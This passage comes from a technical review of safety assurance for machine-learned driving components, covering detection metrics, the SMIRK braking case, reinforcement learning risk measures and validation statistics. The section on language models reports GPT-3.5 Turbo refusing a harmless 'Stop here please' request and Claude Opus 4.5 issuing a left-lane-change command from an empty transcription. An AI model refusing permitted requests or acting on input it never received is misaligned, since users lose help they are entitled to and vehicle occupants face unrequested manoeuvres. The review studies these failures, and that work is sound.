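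People who did not develop the network put together the final test set, which includes difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. One test adds artificial haze to the images until the network fails. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

Hawkins does not convert 0.5 into metres of visibility or relate it to the four fog levels in the requirement, so it is hard to say what the value means on a road. The test was meant to show that the network identifies stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but Hawkins reports no human results. If "high" fog corresponds to more than 0.5, the network fails its requirement there and the developer has to report the failure. Hawkins suggests that the vehicle's engineers might then limit the fog in which the system has to operate.

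The example is a useful demonstration of the process, and Hawkins describes it as one pass through a cycle that a real project would repeat many times. The numbers need more scrutiny, starting with the 95%.

### Which frames the network misses

A car at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in 5.8 seconds. At 30 frames a second, the camera takes about 173 images in that time, and the requirement allows the network to miss the sign in almost nine of them on average. The car needs 32 metres to stop comfortably at a braking rate of 3 m/s², so it has to recognise the sign within the first 48 metres, or about 104 frames.

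Suppose first that each frame has an independent 5% chance of being a miss. The network then misses the sign in about five of the 104 frames. Even if the decision software looked at only ten frames, the chance of a miss in all ten would be about one in 10 trillion.

Now suppose that 1 stop sign in 20 has a certain kind of graffiti, and that the network never recognises those signs but detects every other sign in every frame. Over 20 signs it misses 173 of about 3,460 frames, which is again 5%. The network meets the requirement exactly, but the car drives past 1 stop sign in 20 at full speed unless it has another source of information about the sign, such as a map.

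A third pattern affects even more signs. If the network misses just the first 104 frames, which are 60% of the approach, the vehicle can no longer stop comfortably. This can happen at about 1 sign in 12 while the network still detects stop signs in 95% of all frames.

| Pattern of misses | Frames with a correct detection | Signs detected in time |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 95% | Practically all |
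| 1 sign in 20 never detected | 95% | 19 in 20 |
| 1 sign in 12 detected only in the last 32 metres | About 95% | 11 in 12 |

The original requirement limited how many signs the car could miss, but the requirement on frames derived from it does not. If a car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles and may miss one, a network that never detects 1 sign in 20 will miss ten and still satisfy the requirement on frames. Hawkins noted that a system architect can specify how many frames of detection each sign needs. Requiring the network to detect 199 of every 200 signs in that many frames, before the car is 32 metres away, would have preserved the limit.

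The score is even less reliable when measured on the car's own drives, because the car slows down for the signs it detects and so films them for longer. A comfortable stop takes 4.6 seconds over the last 32 metres, twice as long as driving through. Each detected sign therefore contributes about 242 frames, compared with 173 for an undetected one. The network could miss 1 sign in 15 completely and still score 95%.

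Real detectors produce both scattered and concentrated errors. Abrecht and colleagues describe objects that flicker in and out of detection over a short video even though the scene hardly changes. Decision software can smooth out much of this flicker, but it can do little when the network fails to recognize a damaged sign in every frame because the damage differs from what was in its training data.

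### What mean average precision hides

The first step in calculating mean average precision is to decide which of the network's boxes are correct. The usual test is intersection over union, which is the area that the network's box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box commonly passes if this ratio is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The network gives each box a confidence score, and software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall.

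Average precision summarises this trade-off over a series of thresholds:

average precision = sum of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the n-th threshold. Mean average precision is the mean of the average precision over all object classes.

An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee the 95% detection rate. Suppose a network finds stop signs in 90% of frames without a single false alarm and never finds them in the other 10%. Its average precision is 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, so it passes, even though it misses twice as many frames as the safety requirement allows. Hawkins does tell developers to justify that their threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, including the detection rate.

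The score is also a poor measure of position error in metres. Suppose the car judges distance only from a sign's apparent size, and the network draws its box 10% too narrow and 10% too short. The intersection over union is 0.81, which passes comfortably. At 10 metres, the car places the sign 1.1 metres too far away, which is within the limit of 1.2 metres. At 80 metres, the same proportional error puts the sign almost 9 metres too far away.

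Averaging over classes can hide a complete failure on one of them. If a network scored 0.95 on each of 42 sign classes and zero on stop signs, its mean score would still be 0.93. Hawkins avoids this by applying the requirement to stop signs specifically.

Overlap also gives opposite errors the same score. A box that covers a whole pedestrian and an equal area of empty road has an intersection over union of 0.5, and so does a box that covers half of the pedestrian and nothing else. The second is more dangerous, because the car may try to drive through the half it has not detected. *USC* (2022) proposes measuring how much of the real object the box covers, which gives 100% for the first box and 50% for the second. It combines this with a comparison of the predicted and true distances, and identifies many unsafe situations in tests of 3D object detectors.

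### Weighting errors by danger

Average precision also counts every object equally. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give the example of two vehicles, one heading straight for the car and the other driving away faster than the car is moving. Missing the first could cause a crash, while missing the second hardly matters.

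They give each object three weights between 0 and 1. One depends on its distance now, another on how close it will come if nobody changes speed or direction, and the third on how soon it will get there. Each weight follows the same curve, 1 − (x/limit)², and is zero beyond the limit. The combined weight is

1 − (1 − distance weight) × (1 − closest-approach weight) × (1 − time weight)

With limits of 20 metres for both distances and 8 seconds for the time, a vehicle 10 metres away that will pass within 5 metres in 4 seconds has weights of 0.75, 0.94 and 0.75, which combine to more than 0.99. A vehicle that is moving away has a combined weight of 0.44 at 15 metres and zero at more than 20 metres.

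Ceccarelli and Montecchi applied this to nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, considering only cars. They tried 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detection had to be within half a metre of the true position, the ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 of these combinations. With a tolerance of 4 metres, it differed in 1,425. The detector with the best ordinary score often lost first place, although the gaps between the leading detectors were small.

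These results show that the choice of measure can determine which detector a developer selects. Driving tests are needed to find out whether the detector that ranks first under the new measure would also cause fewer crashes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compares several detection scores, including one weighted by distance, with collisions in a simulator.

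Ceccarelli and Montecchi's version of recall also has a flaw. It adds up the detector's estimated weights for the objects it finds, then divides by the sum of the true weights of all the objects. Suppose two vehicles each have a true weight of 0.5. If the detector misses one and overestimates how close the other is, giving it a weight of 1, the overestimate offsets the miss and the score is a perfect 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 1. Using the true weights in both sums would prevent this.

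*Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports recall separately for objects with different risks of collision, starting with those that pose an imminent risk, so that good results on distant traffic cannot offset a missed vehicle just ahead. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) predicts whether an object will come closer than a safe distance and also estimates how severe a collision would be.

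None of this weighting protects groups, such as wheelchair users, that are rare but no closer to the car than anyone else, so the developer still needs separate results for each group. Abrecht and colleagues recommend evaluating such "slices" of the data, and Burton lists an equal distribution of errors across input classes as one guarantee a developer can require.

A worst-group threshold turns this into a pass mark. The developer requires 95% recall for whichever group has the lowest recall, rather than 95% overall. The network then cannot pass by improving only on people it already detects well. The drawback is that every group needs labels and enough test images to measure its recall reliably.

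### A pedestrian brake with a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens without such a threshold. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. The researchers, from Swedish institutes and companies, published its code, data and complete safety case. They followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning.

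SMIRK is designed for simple operating conditions: a straightforward country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the image passes this check, which is meant to prevent braking for cones or other objects that the first network mistakes for people.

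The team judged needless braking much harder to control than a missed pedestrian, as in the ASIL ratings of emergency brakes. The limits in the table therefore allow the system to miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians but to make a false detection in only 0.1% of images. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so they exclude the crouching adult.

The team trained the detector on three of the simulator's eight kinds of pedestrian and kept another three for the final test: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. People who had not developed the network ran that test on 208,884 images.

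| Requirement | Limit in the test | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections. The check solved that problem, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the complete component met every requirement. However, they tested it against a limit that allows 3% of sequences to fail, while their written requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, which allows only 1% to fail. The component failed on 2.3% of sequences, so it does not meet the written requirement.

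The results by group reveal a more serious problem:

| Pedestrian | Images with a miss, detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The child accounts for the most misses, but 4,035 of the 4,329 occurred more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover. The detector did very well with the road worker until the check overrode it. All the additional misses for the three pedestrians were within 50 metres.

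Borg and colleagues do not give a separate miss rate for the road worker at that distance, but their other figures imply a rate of roughly 8% (about 2,590 misses in some 31,000 images), which is above the 7% limit. The miss rate for the three pedestrians together is 3.2%, well below the limit. The component would have failed a worst-group threshold. Mean average precision would not have revealed the problem, because the average precision for the road worker was still 0.97.

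The probable reason is that the training images showed a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in business clothes, so a road worker was unlike the people in them. Koopman and Widen had imagined a network that failed to recognise a construction worker in yellow, but SMIRK's network recognised the worker and a safety mechanism discarded the detection.

SMIRK also prolongs single errors, because once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it regardless of later images. The team adopted this rule because only one object ever appears in a scene. The rule is sensible when the object is a cone, but if it is a road worker, an error on one frame can cancel the emergency brake for the rest of the approach.

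Tests of the whole system did not expose this. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and prevented 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started too close for the car to stop. Only four of the 25 scenarios featured the road worker, and repeating the scenarios with slightly different speeds and distances did not reveal the problem either.

Borg and colleagues did look for weak groups. They examined the child separately because the detector alone had performed worst on it, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. They should have repeated the comparison for all three pedestrians after adding the check. They deserve credit for publishing enough detail for others to do so, and they state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

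### Lists of weaknesses and what the standards omit

A developer can look for such problems more systematically with a catalogue of known weaknesses. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch, list 14 "safety concerns" about neural networks for perception, expanding an earlier list of nine by Willers and colleagues. A safety concern is a possible source of a functional insufficiency. They sort the concerns into four categories according to where each one comes from:

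| Category | Examples of concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can specify every situation; the world changes after training |
| Data | Wrong labels; nearly identical images in the training and test sets; training data that differ from what the car sees |
| The network | Small changes to an image alter the result; confidence scores are unreliable; people cannot follow how the network reaches a result |
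| Evaluation | Scores that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

Several of these apply to the stop-sign example. Its training images came from a different camera than the car's, although Hawkins judged the two comparable. Both the training data and the final test also include synthetic weather. If the same software makes the haze for both, the network could learn to cope with that software's haze and still fail in real fog. The SMIRK road worker example involves both a gap in the data and an evaluation that relied on totals.

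The four categories also help a company decide who should deal with each concern, since data engineers can correct labels but cannot stop new kinds of vehicle from appearing on the road. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. A detector trained before they appeared would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The catalogue covers only problems because, Abrecht and colleagues argue, remedies depend too much on the particular system.

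In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) checked a shorter list of five such weaknesses against existing standards and concluded that the standards do not fully cover them. The five are poor performance on unfamiliar data, heavy demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, and sensitivity to small or malicious changes in the input.

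In Pavlitska and colleagues' comparison, only UL 4600 covers all five topics, and ISO 26262 covers none. ISO 21448 covers unfamiliar data, implausible outputs and sensitivity to changes. ISO/PAS 8800 covers unfamiliar data, sensitivity to changes and computing demand, but not implausible outputs. Pavlitska and colleagues write that ISO/PAS 8800 also addresses explainability, but they leave that entry blank in their table.

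That last result doesn't contradict their conclusion, although it seems to, because the comparison would count robustness as covered even if a standard required it without stating how much haze a network must tolerate. A developer who used all of these standards together would know to consider every weakness on the list, but would still have to choose the thresholds.

Pavlitska and colleagues also rated the risk of each limitation, using the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and a similar method for cyberattacks. They rated poor performance on unfamiliar data and sensitivity to input changes as the most critical. An attacker can exploit either one, for example with a sticker that makes the network classify a vehicle as empty road. Such an event could count as very rare in an analysis of accidental failures, but an attacker can cause it at will.

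The ratings are based on the researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge, not on incident data. Some of the hazards also fit ISO 26262 poorly. The researchers count "inability to validate or debug" a network as a hazard, but under the standard a hazard should be something the vehicle does. An unexplainable network is dangerous because it makes other failures harder to find. In SMIRK's case, the team could have found the failure without explaining either network, by comparing the miss rates for three pedestrians.

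## Learned components that estimate, plan or control

Engineers can test a pedestrian detector on stored images, because its output for one image does not directly change the next. A network that steers is harder to test, because if it turns the wheel slightly too far to the left, the next image is taken from too far left, and the network may perform worse on that image.

### Errors that change the next input

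Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, calculate how far a car drifts sideways when its steering is slightly wrong:

sideways drift = v² × T² × steering error ÷ (2 × L)

Here v is the car's speed, T is the error's duration, L is the distance between the axles, and the steering error is an angle in radians. The simulated car drives at 20 mph with 0.67 metres of free lane on each side. A steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up that space in 1.85 seconds. At 60 mph, the same error uses it up in 0.62 seconds, well below the roughly 1.5 seconds a driver needs to react to a surprise. A driver may therefore have time to correct the same output at one speed but not at another.

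The direction of the errors also matters, because errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel, while errors of the same size in one direction add up.

Errors can also grow because they put the car in positions the network rarely saw in training. Many driving networks learn by copying recorded human driving, and people usually stay near the middle of the lane. Suppose a network runs ten steps a second and each step adds 1 centimetre of error to the car's position. If the network also corrects 5% of the existing offset at each step, the car never drifts more than 20 centimetres from the middle. But if it steers worse away from the middle, so that the existing offset grows by 5% at each step, the car drifts the full 67 centimetres in about three seconds.

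Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such growth can be exponential even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. Their result applies to controllers that learn only from recordings and respond smoothly and predictably to their input. In a simulation of a system they designed to be difficult, every learned controller ended up with larger errors than no control at all. The result shows that a low error on recorded driving cannot by itself guarantee a low error on the road, but it is a worst case and does not show that an ordinary lane-keeping network behaves this way.

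The same researchers found that the problem shrinks if the recordings cover enough of the area around the expert's path, or if the controller commits to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. Ghalan and colleagues used a third remedy. They let their network drive, obtained corrections from an expert controller whenever the car wandered, and retrained the network on them.

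### Which standards apply

ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to both a network that steers by camera and a learned engine controller, but ISO 21448 applies only to the steering network. The engine controller might add power when the driver releases the accelerator pedal, but only at an unusual combination of altitude and temperature. Nothing has broken, so this behavior resembles the functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends that standard's concepts to cover it.

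ISO/PAS 8800 gives less specific guidance for controllers that learn by trial and reward than for detectors. ISO does not restrict the document to particular AI methods, but its detailed clause on deriving requirements is for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers. These controllers have no such examples, so their developers can follow the general workflow but have to adapt the detailed guidance.

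### A learned estimate of battery charge

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network that estimates how full an electric car's battery is from voltage, current and temperature. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. If the battery is 95% full and the estimate is 75%, a charger that relies on the estimate will try to add another 25%. Overcharging can make the battery release gas into the passenger compartment or, in extreme cases, cause thermal runaway, in which the battery keeps heating itself. During a drive, the same error would mainly make the car report too little range.

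The main safety requirement is that a wrong estimate must not lead to thermal runaway. Skoglund and colleagues assign this requirement to a monitor, a simple component without machine learning that checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. They do not assign an ASIL or set a limit on the estimation error.

ISO 26262 applies to the battery function as a whole and to its conventional parts, including the monitor, while ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the network. Under this division, the network can go without safety requirements only if the monitor can catch every dangerous failure. Skoglund and colleagues therefore went through ISO 26262's measures against sensor failures and assigned each to the monitor or the network. The measures assigned to the network include coping with readings that are stuck at a plausible value, shifted by a constant amount or out of range. They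 also wanted evidence that the training data were representative and remained valid once the car was in use.

They tested a network that other researchers had trained, which bases each estimate on the previous 300 readings. The computer stores each reading as 64 bits. In each run, they fixed one bit of the voltage, current or temperature at 0 or 1 for an entire battery discharge, then compared the network's estimates with those from the original data.

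Some of these faults changed the estimates greatly. Faults in the voltage readings had the largest effect and faults in the temperature readings had the smallest, even though digits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings most. The effect also depended on the state of the battery. For example, when the eleventh digit of the voltage was stuck at 1, the estimate changed significantly only below about 44% charge.

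This is because of how the numbers are stored. The network receives readings between 0 and 1, and this fault leaves a reading of 0.8 unchanged but turns 0.4 into 1.6, which a simple range check would catch. If the same digit is stuck at 0, however, 0.8 becomes 0.2, which is a valid reading and much harder to recognise as wrong.

The experiment shows that this network needs protection from faulty inputs, but it reveals less about overcharging. Skoglund and colleagues reported how far the estimates moved, but not whether they moved in the dangerous direction. They used data from discharging, although they expect similar results for charging. They left the monitor for future work. A stuck digit is also a hardware fault, which ISO 26262 already covers. Finding a weakness in what the network has learned would require other tests, such as one with an old battery on a very cold morning.

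### How expected return permits catastrophes

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives numerical rewards for the results. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe the standard aim as maximising the expected total reward, or expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The policy π is the controller's rule for choosing actions, and r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later rewards less weight. E is the average over all possible outcomes, including catastrophes.

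Suppose that following other cars very closely gains 1 unit per hour in saved time, but has a one-in-a-million chance per hour of a crash that costs 100,000 units. Ignoring the discount, the expected return per hour is

1 − 0.000001 × 100,000 = 0.9

If keeping a safe distance earns 0, the learner learns to follow closely. The training has worked correctly, since following closely has the higher expected return. But 10,000 cars that each drove this way for 300 hours a year would have three such crashes a year.

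The developer could raise the penalty above 1 million units, so that the expected loss from crashes exceeds the value of the time saved by close following. However, with any finite penalty, enough saved time can still make up for a crash, and the penalty affects learning only through crashes the learner has some information about. In 100,000 hours of simulated close following, there is a 90% chance that no crash occurs. If none does, a learner that relies on those hours alone will value the manoeuvre at 1 unit per hour, whatever the penalty.

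Discounting can weaken the penalty further. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the controller acts ten times a second, the penalty for a crash ten seconds after an action shrinks to 37% of its full value when the learner evaluates that action.

### Limiting the cost or the worst cases

A constrained objective separates safety from reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

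maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

R is the total reward for a drive τ, C is its total cost, and κ is the limit on the expected cost. If the cost counts fatal crashes and the limit is one per 10 million hours, close following is ten times over the limit and is unacceptable however much time it saves.

But the limit still applies to an average. Suppose the developer combines all kinds of damage into one cost, counts a fatal crash as 100,000 units and allows 0.2 units per hour. Close following has an expected cost of 0.1, so it passes. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises limits on expected cost because they can overlook rare events with severe consequences. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a version with several costs, each with its own limit. A developer could use this to limit deaths separately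 from scratched paint, much as the quantitative risk norm does.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the worst outcomes. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define it as

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α VaR_x(Z) dx

Z is the return, and VaR_x is the return at the boundary of the worst share x of outcomes. CVaR is therefore the average return over the worst share α. For close following, with each hour as one outcome, it depends heavily on α:

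| Share of hours included (α) | Average return for close following |
|---|---|
| 100%, the ordinary expected return | 0.9 |
| Worst 20% | 0.5 |
| Worst 5% | −1 |
| Worst 1% | −9 |

Keeping a safe distance scores 0 in every row. A learner that maximises CVaR over the worst 5% of hours will therefore keep a safe distance, but one that uses the worst 20% will still follow closely. The developer can also limit the CVaR of the cost rather than its average, as *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) explains.

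A betting game in Mead and colleagues' experiments shows the difference in behaviour. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, about 268 tokens, but the player loses everything in 74% of games. A player who maximises CVaR bets more cautiously.

Losses in that game are common enough to learn from, whereas a sample of 10,000 hours of close following has a 99% chance of containing no crash. If it contains none, the worst 5% of hours all have a return of 1, so the estimated CVaR is also 1, even though the true value is −1. The usual training method compares the returns in that worst 5% with the return at its boundary. These returns are identical here, so the learner gets no signal to change its behaviour. A constrained objective has the same weakness, because crashes that never appear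 in the data add nothing to the estimate being constrained.

Much research on CVaR is about using data more efficiently. At a level of 5%, the usual method discards 95% of the simulated drives. Mead and colleagues keep them all but cap the highest returns, and prove that the best policy stays the same if the cap is set correctly. Luo and Delage add a second objective that can also make use of every drive. These methods speed up learning from the bad outcomes in the data, but they cannot add crashes that the data lacks.

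Extreme value theory offers a partial remedy by fitting a curve to moderately bad outcomes and extending it to worse ones. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) used it to train networks that protect an investor against large market movements. These networks had smaller losses in extreme scenarios than networks trained on the usual CVaR estimate, and behaved similarly in normal conditions.

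For a vehicle, this could work if crashes are more severe versions of near misses, for example if the vehicle brakes slightly later in a crash than in a near miss. It would not reveal a failure with a separate cause, such as when a network brakes perfectly for everyone except crouching adults. A developer can make crouching adults more common in the simulator than in traffic and correct the averages afterwards, but only if the developer has already thought of that case.

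### End-to-end driving

An end-to-end system turns sensor data into a driving plan or command, and its developers train it for the final driving behaviour. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types. A monolithic system is a single model that turns sensor data into control commands. A modular system keeps separate parts, such as perception and planning, with defined connections between them, but developers train the parts together.

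Whether a system is monolithic or modular affects which requirements engineers can check. "Detect stop signs in 95% of frames" does not apply directly to a monolithic network that outputs only steering and braking, because it never reports a stop sign. Engineers can still require the car to stop at the line, but if it does not, they cannot easily tell whether the network failed to detect the sign or detected it and planned badly. A modular system may report the sign, in which case engineers can measure its detection rate, but they also have to check that the planner uses the detection.

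*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent systems and finds that many keep some internal structure, such as maps of occupied space or a set of candidate paths. For Guan and colleagues, the important design question is where to keep stable interfaces for safety checks and debugging. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) demonstrates that even an end-to-end model not designed for this can pass some intermediate results to a separate safety layer. But Guan and colleagues warn that joint training can produce shortcuts, where the planner relies on the car's own speed or route and uses the camera too little. A good detection score would then be poor evidence of safe driving.

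Kou and colleagues argue that conventional safety analysis does not suit these systems, because it mainly looks for components that fail. They instead looked for unsafe control actions, such as a late command, in a modular highway-driving system, and extended the search to data collection and training. This let them trace hazards to causes such as an incomplete set of simulated road scenes. Engineers can attach requirements to what the analysis finds, but it does not measure how often the hazards occur. It also requires internal modules to examine, which a monolithic network lacks.

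Developers often evaluate end-to-end systems by comparing their planned path with a human driver's recorded path. Guan and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since the comparison can penalise a safe alternative and cannot show whether the system recovers from its own mistakes. Averaging the results can also hide a lethal error. If a system's planned path is 0.3 metres from the human path in 999 scenes, but in one more scene it runs 12 metres too far and through a pedestrian, the average distance rises only from 0.30 to 0.31 metres.

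Testing a system in a simulator reveals more, because the system has to deal with the results of its actions. The two kinds of test can rank systems differently, and Guan and colleagues recommend using both. They also report that strong systems can perform much worse when a familiar scene changes, a weakness that doesn't show in the overall driving score.

Ghalan and colleagues set a requirement on the output itself, limiting a lasting steering error to 0.84 degrees, a figure they derived from the width of the lane. They then used formal verification, which calculates a guaranteed bound on a network's output for a range of inputs. For fog, night and low sun, the range included the clear image, the fully altered one and every blend in between.

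They tested four small networks, two on a simulated highway and two on a city road with tighter bends. All six informative results on the highway agreed with the simulated drives, as did four of six on the city road. The other two failed the calculation, although the car had stayed in its lane, because the calculation also allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to vary along the road.

Two of the results that agree are less convincing than they look. A network trained only on clear images left its lane on the city road in both fog and low sun. With fog and sun at the full strength used in those drives, its calculated steering error was 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. The error exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths, and Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test conditions. But the car never drove at those strengths, so the errors calculated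 there cannot explain why it left its lane.

The averaging may be a better explanation. Ghalan and colleagues compare the limit with the average steering error over a whole lap, which takes more than 200 seconds. A two-second error of ten times the limit would take the car out of its lane but add less than a tenth of the limit to that average. They first tried the worst single frame, but that rejected networks that drove well. An average over about two seconds would fit their derivation better than either.

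### Language models that take driving commands

Some researchers now use large language models to turn spoken requests into driving commands. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer could build a convincing safety argument for such a system. It focuses on delayed steering and two possible causes, slow responses and poor value alignment.

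In ISO/PAS 8800, value alignment means that an AI system's behaviour fits human values and what people intend the system to do. Feakins and colleagues found only a few short sections on it in the document. The document's suggestions include adversarial testing, an ethical framework, specifying values and shaping the rewards used in training. A carmaker that buys access to a general-purpose model can apply some of these only in part, because it has no control over the model's original training. It can write instructions for the model, but Feakins and colleagues consider this untested in safety-critical use.

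Delay is a more familiar engineering problem, which they treat under ISO 21448. They tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes speech and has a language model choose a driving command. Each model received 30 spoken requests for highways, junctions and parking. The distances in this table are for a car at 50 km/h:

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay |
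|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | More than 17.5 s | 105 s | 1.5 km |

Transcription alone took between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds on average, so a faster language model would not have been enough for an urgent command.

The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, responded to the request "Stop here please" by saying that it could not assist. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training apparently led the model to refuse a harmless one. When the transcription of "Slow down and move to the right lane" came out empty, Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a command to change to the left lane.

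The models' outputs matched those of the system's simple keyword rules in 57% to 70% of cases, but agreement with the rules is a poor measure of safety. The rules mapped "Please speed up" to a change to the left lane, so Feakins and colleagues treat them as a basis for comparison and not as correct answers.

Thirty requests per model are enough to show that these failures can happen, which is all Feakins and colleagues claim, but too few to estimate how often. Their conclusion that models that reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for vehicles goes further than their evidence. They measured one such model and abandoned another because it was too slow. A 17-second delay rules out emergency steering but might be acceptable for choosing a car park.

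Feakins and colleagues mainly propose a reusable structure for the safety argument. For value alignment, the developer has to justify the choice of model, test it in the vehicle and add safeguards around it. For delay, the developer has to justify the computing hardware and the choice of model, and keep testing and monitoring response times. Feakins and colleagues mark several parts of the argument as incomplete, including the safety monitor, because nobody has shown how it would work. They suggest that developers use the same structure to assess smaller and faster models.

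Another option is to use the language model only during training. Guan and colleagues describe a system called DiMA, which transfers a language model's knowledge to a smaller network that then drives the car on its own. This avoids the language model's delay, but the smaller network may lose the ability to reason about rare situations, which is one of the main reasons for using a language model.

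## How far testing can show that a failure is rare enough

Suppose a driverless car has driven for n hours without a fatal crash, and its developer wants to know how high the true rate of fatal crashes could still be. If that rate is a constant λ per hour and the crashes are independent of each other, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−λn). The developer looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

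e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

If a car is tested for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without a failure, for example, the bound is one failure per 1,000 hours. A car with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. One failure during the test raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

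The rule also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours the car will later drive, and that somebody notices every failure. Both assumptions are doubtful for a learned detector. If it misses only crouching adults, a long test in a district where nobody crouches in the road gives a very low upper bound on the failure rate, which is wrong for a district where people do.

### From the EU criterion to a validation target

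EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. This figure covers all causes combined. A manufacturer may use other metrics if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of the regulation in March 2026 but did not change this footnote.

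The figure comes from overall EU accident data, according to guidance on the regulation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), so it reflects drunk and careless drivers as well as good ones. But as Nolte and colleagues pointed out, the regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a competent and careful driver. A car that only just meets the figure in the footnote could therefore still pose an unreasonable risk under that definition.

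By the rule of three, showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours without a death. This is the validation target for a developer who relies on counting deaths. The EU has so far allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The 2026 amendment prepares for unlimited numbers, but only of cars that park themselves, at no more than 30 km/h.

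Good cars can also fail this test. A car whose true rate is 10⁻⁷ has a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death, and a car ten times safer has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to allow for one death has to plan for 47 million hours.

The developer can test for fewer hours by counting dangerous behaviour instead of deaths. In the earlier example of the ISO 21448 formula, a limit of one pedestrian death per 100 million hours allowed a detector to stop working once per 50,000 hours, if the failures came at random moments. The validation target is then 150,000 hours, compared with 300 million for deaths. But if the detector fails only when somebody is crouching in the road, the permitted rate is one failure per 5 million hours and the target rises to 15 million. A developer who wrongly assumed random failures would stop testing after a hundredth of the necessary time.

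### A new version starts a new count

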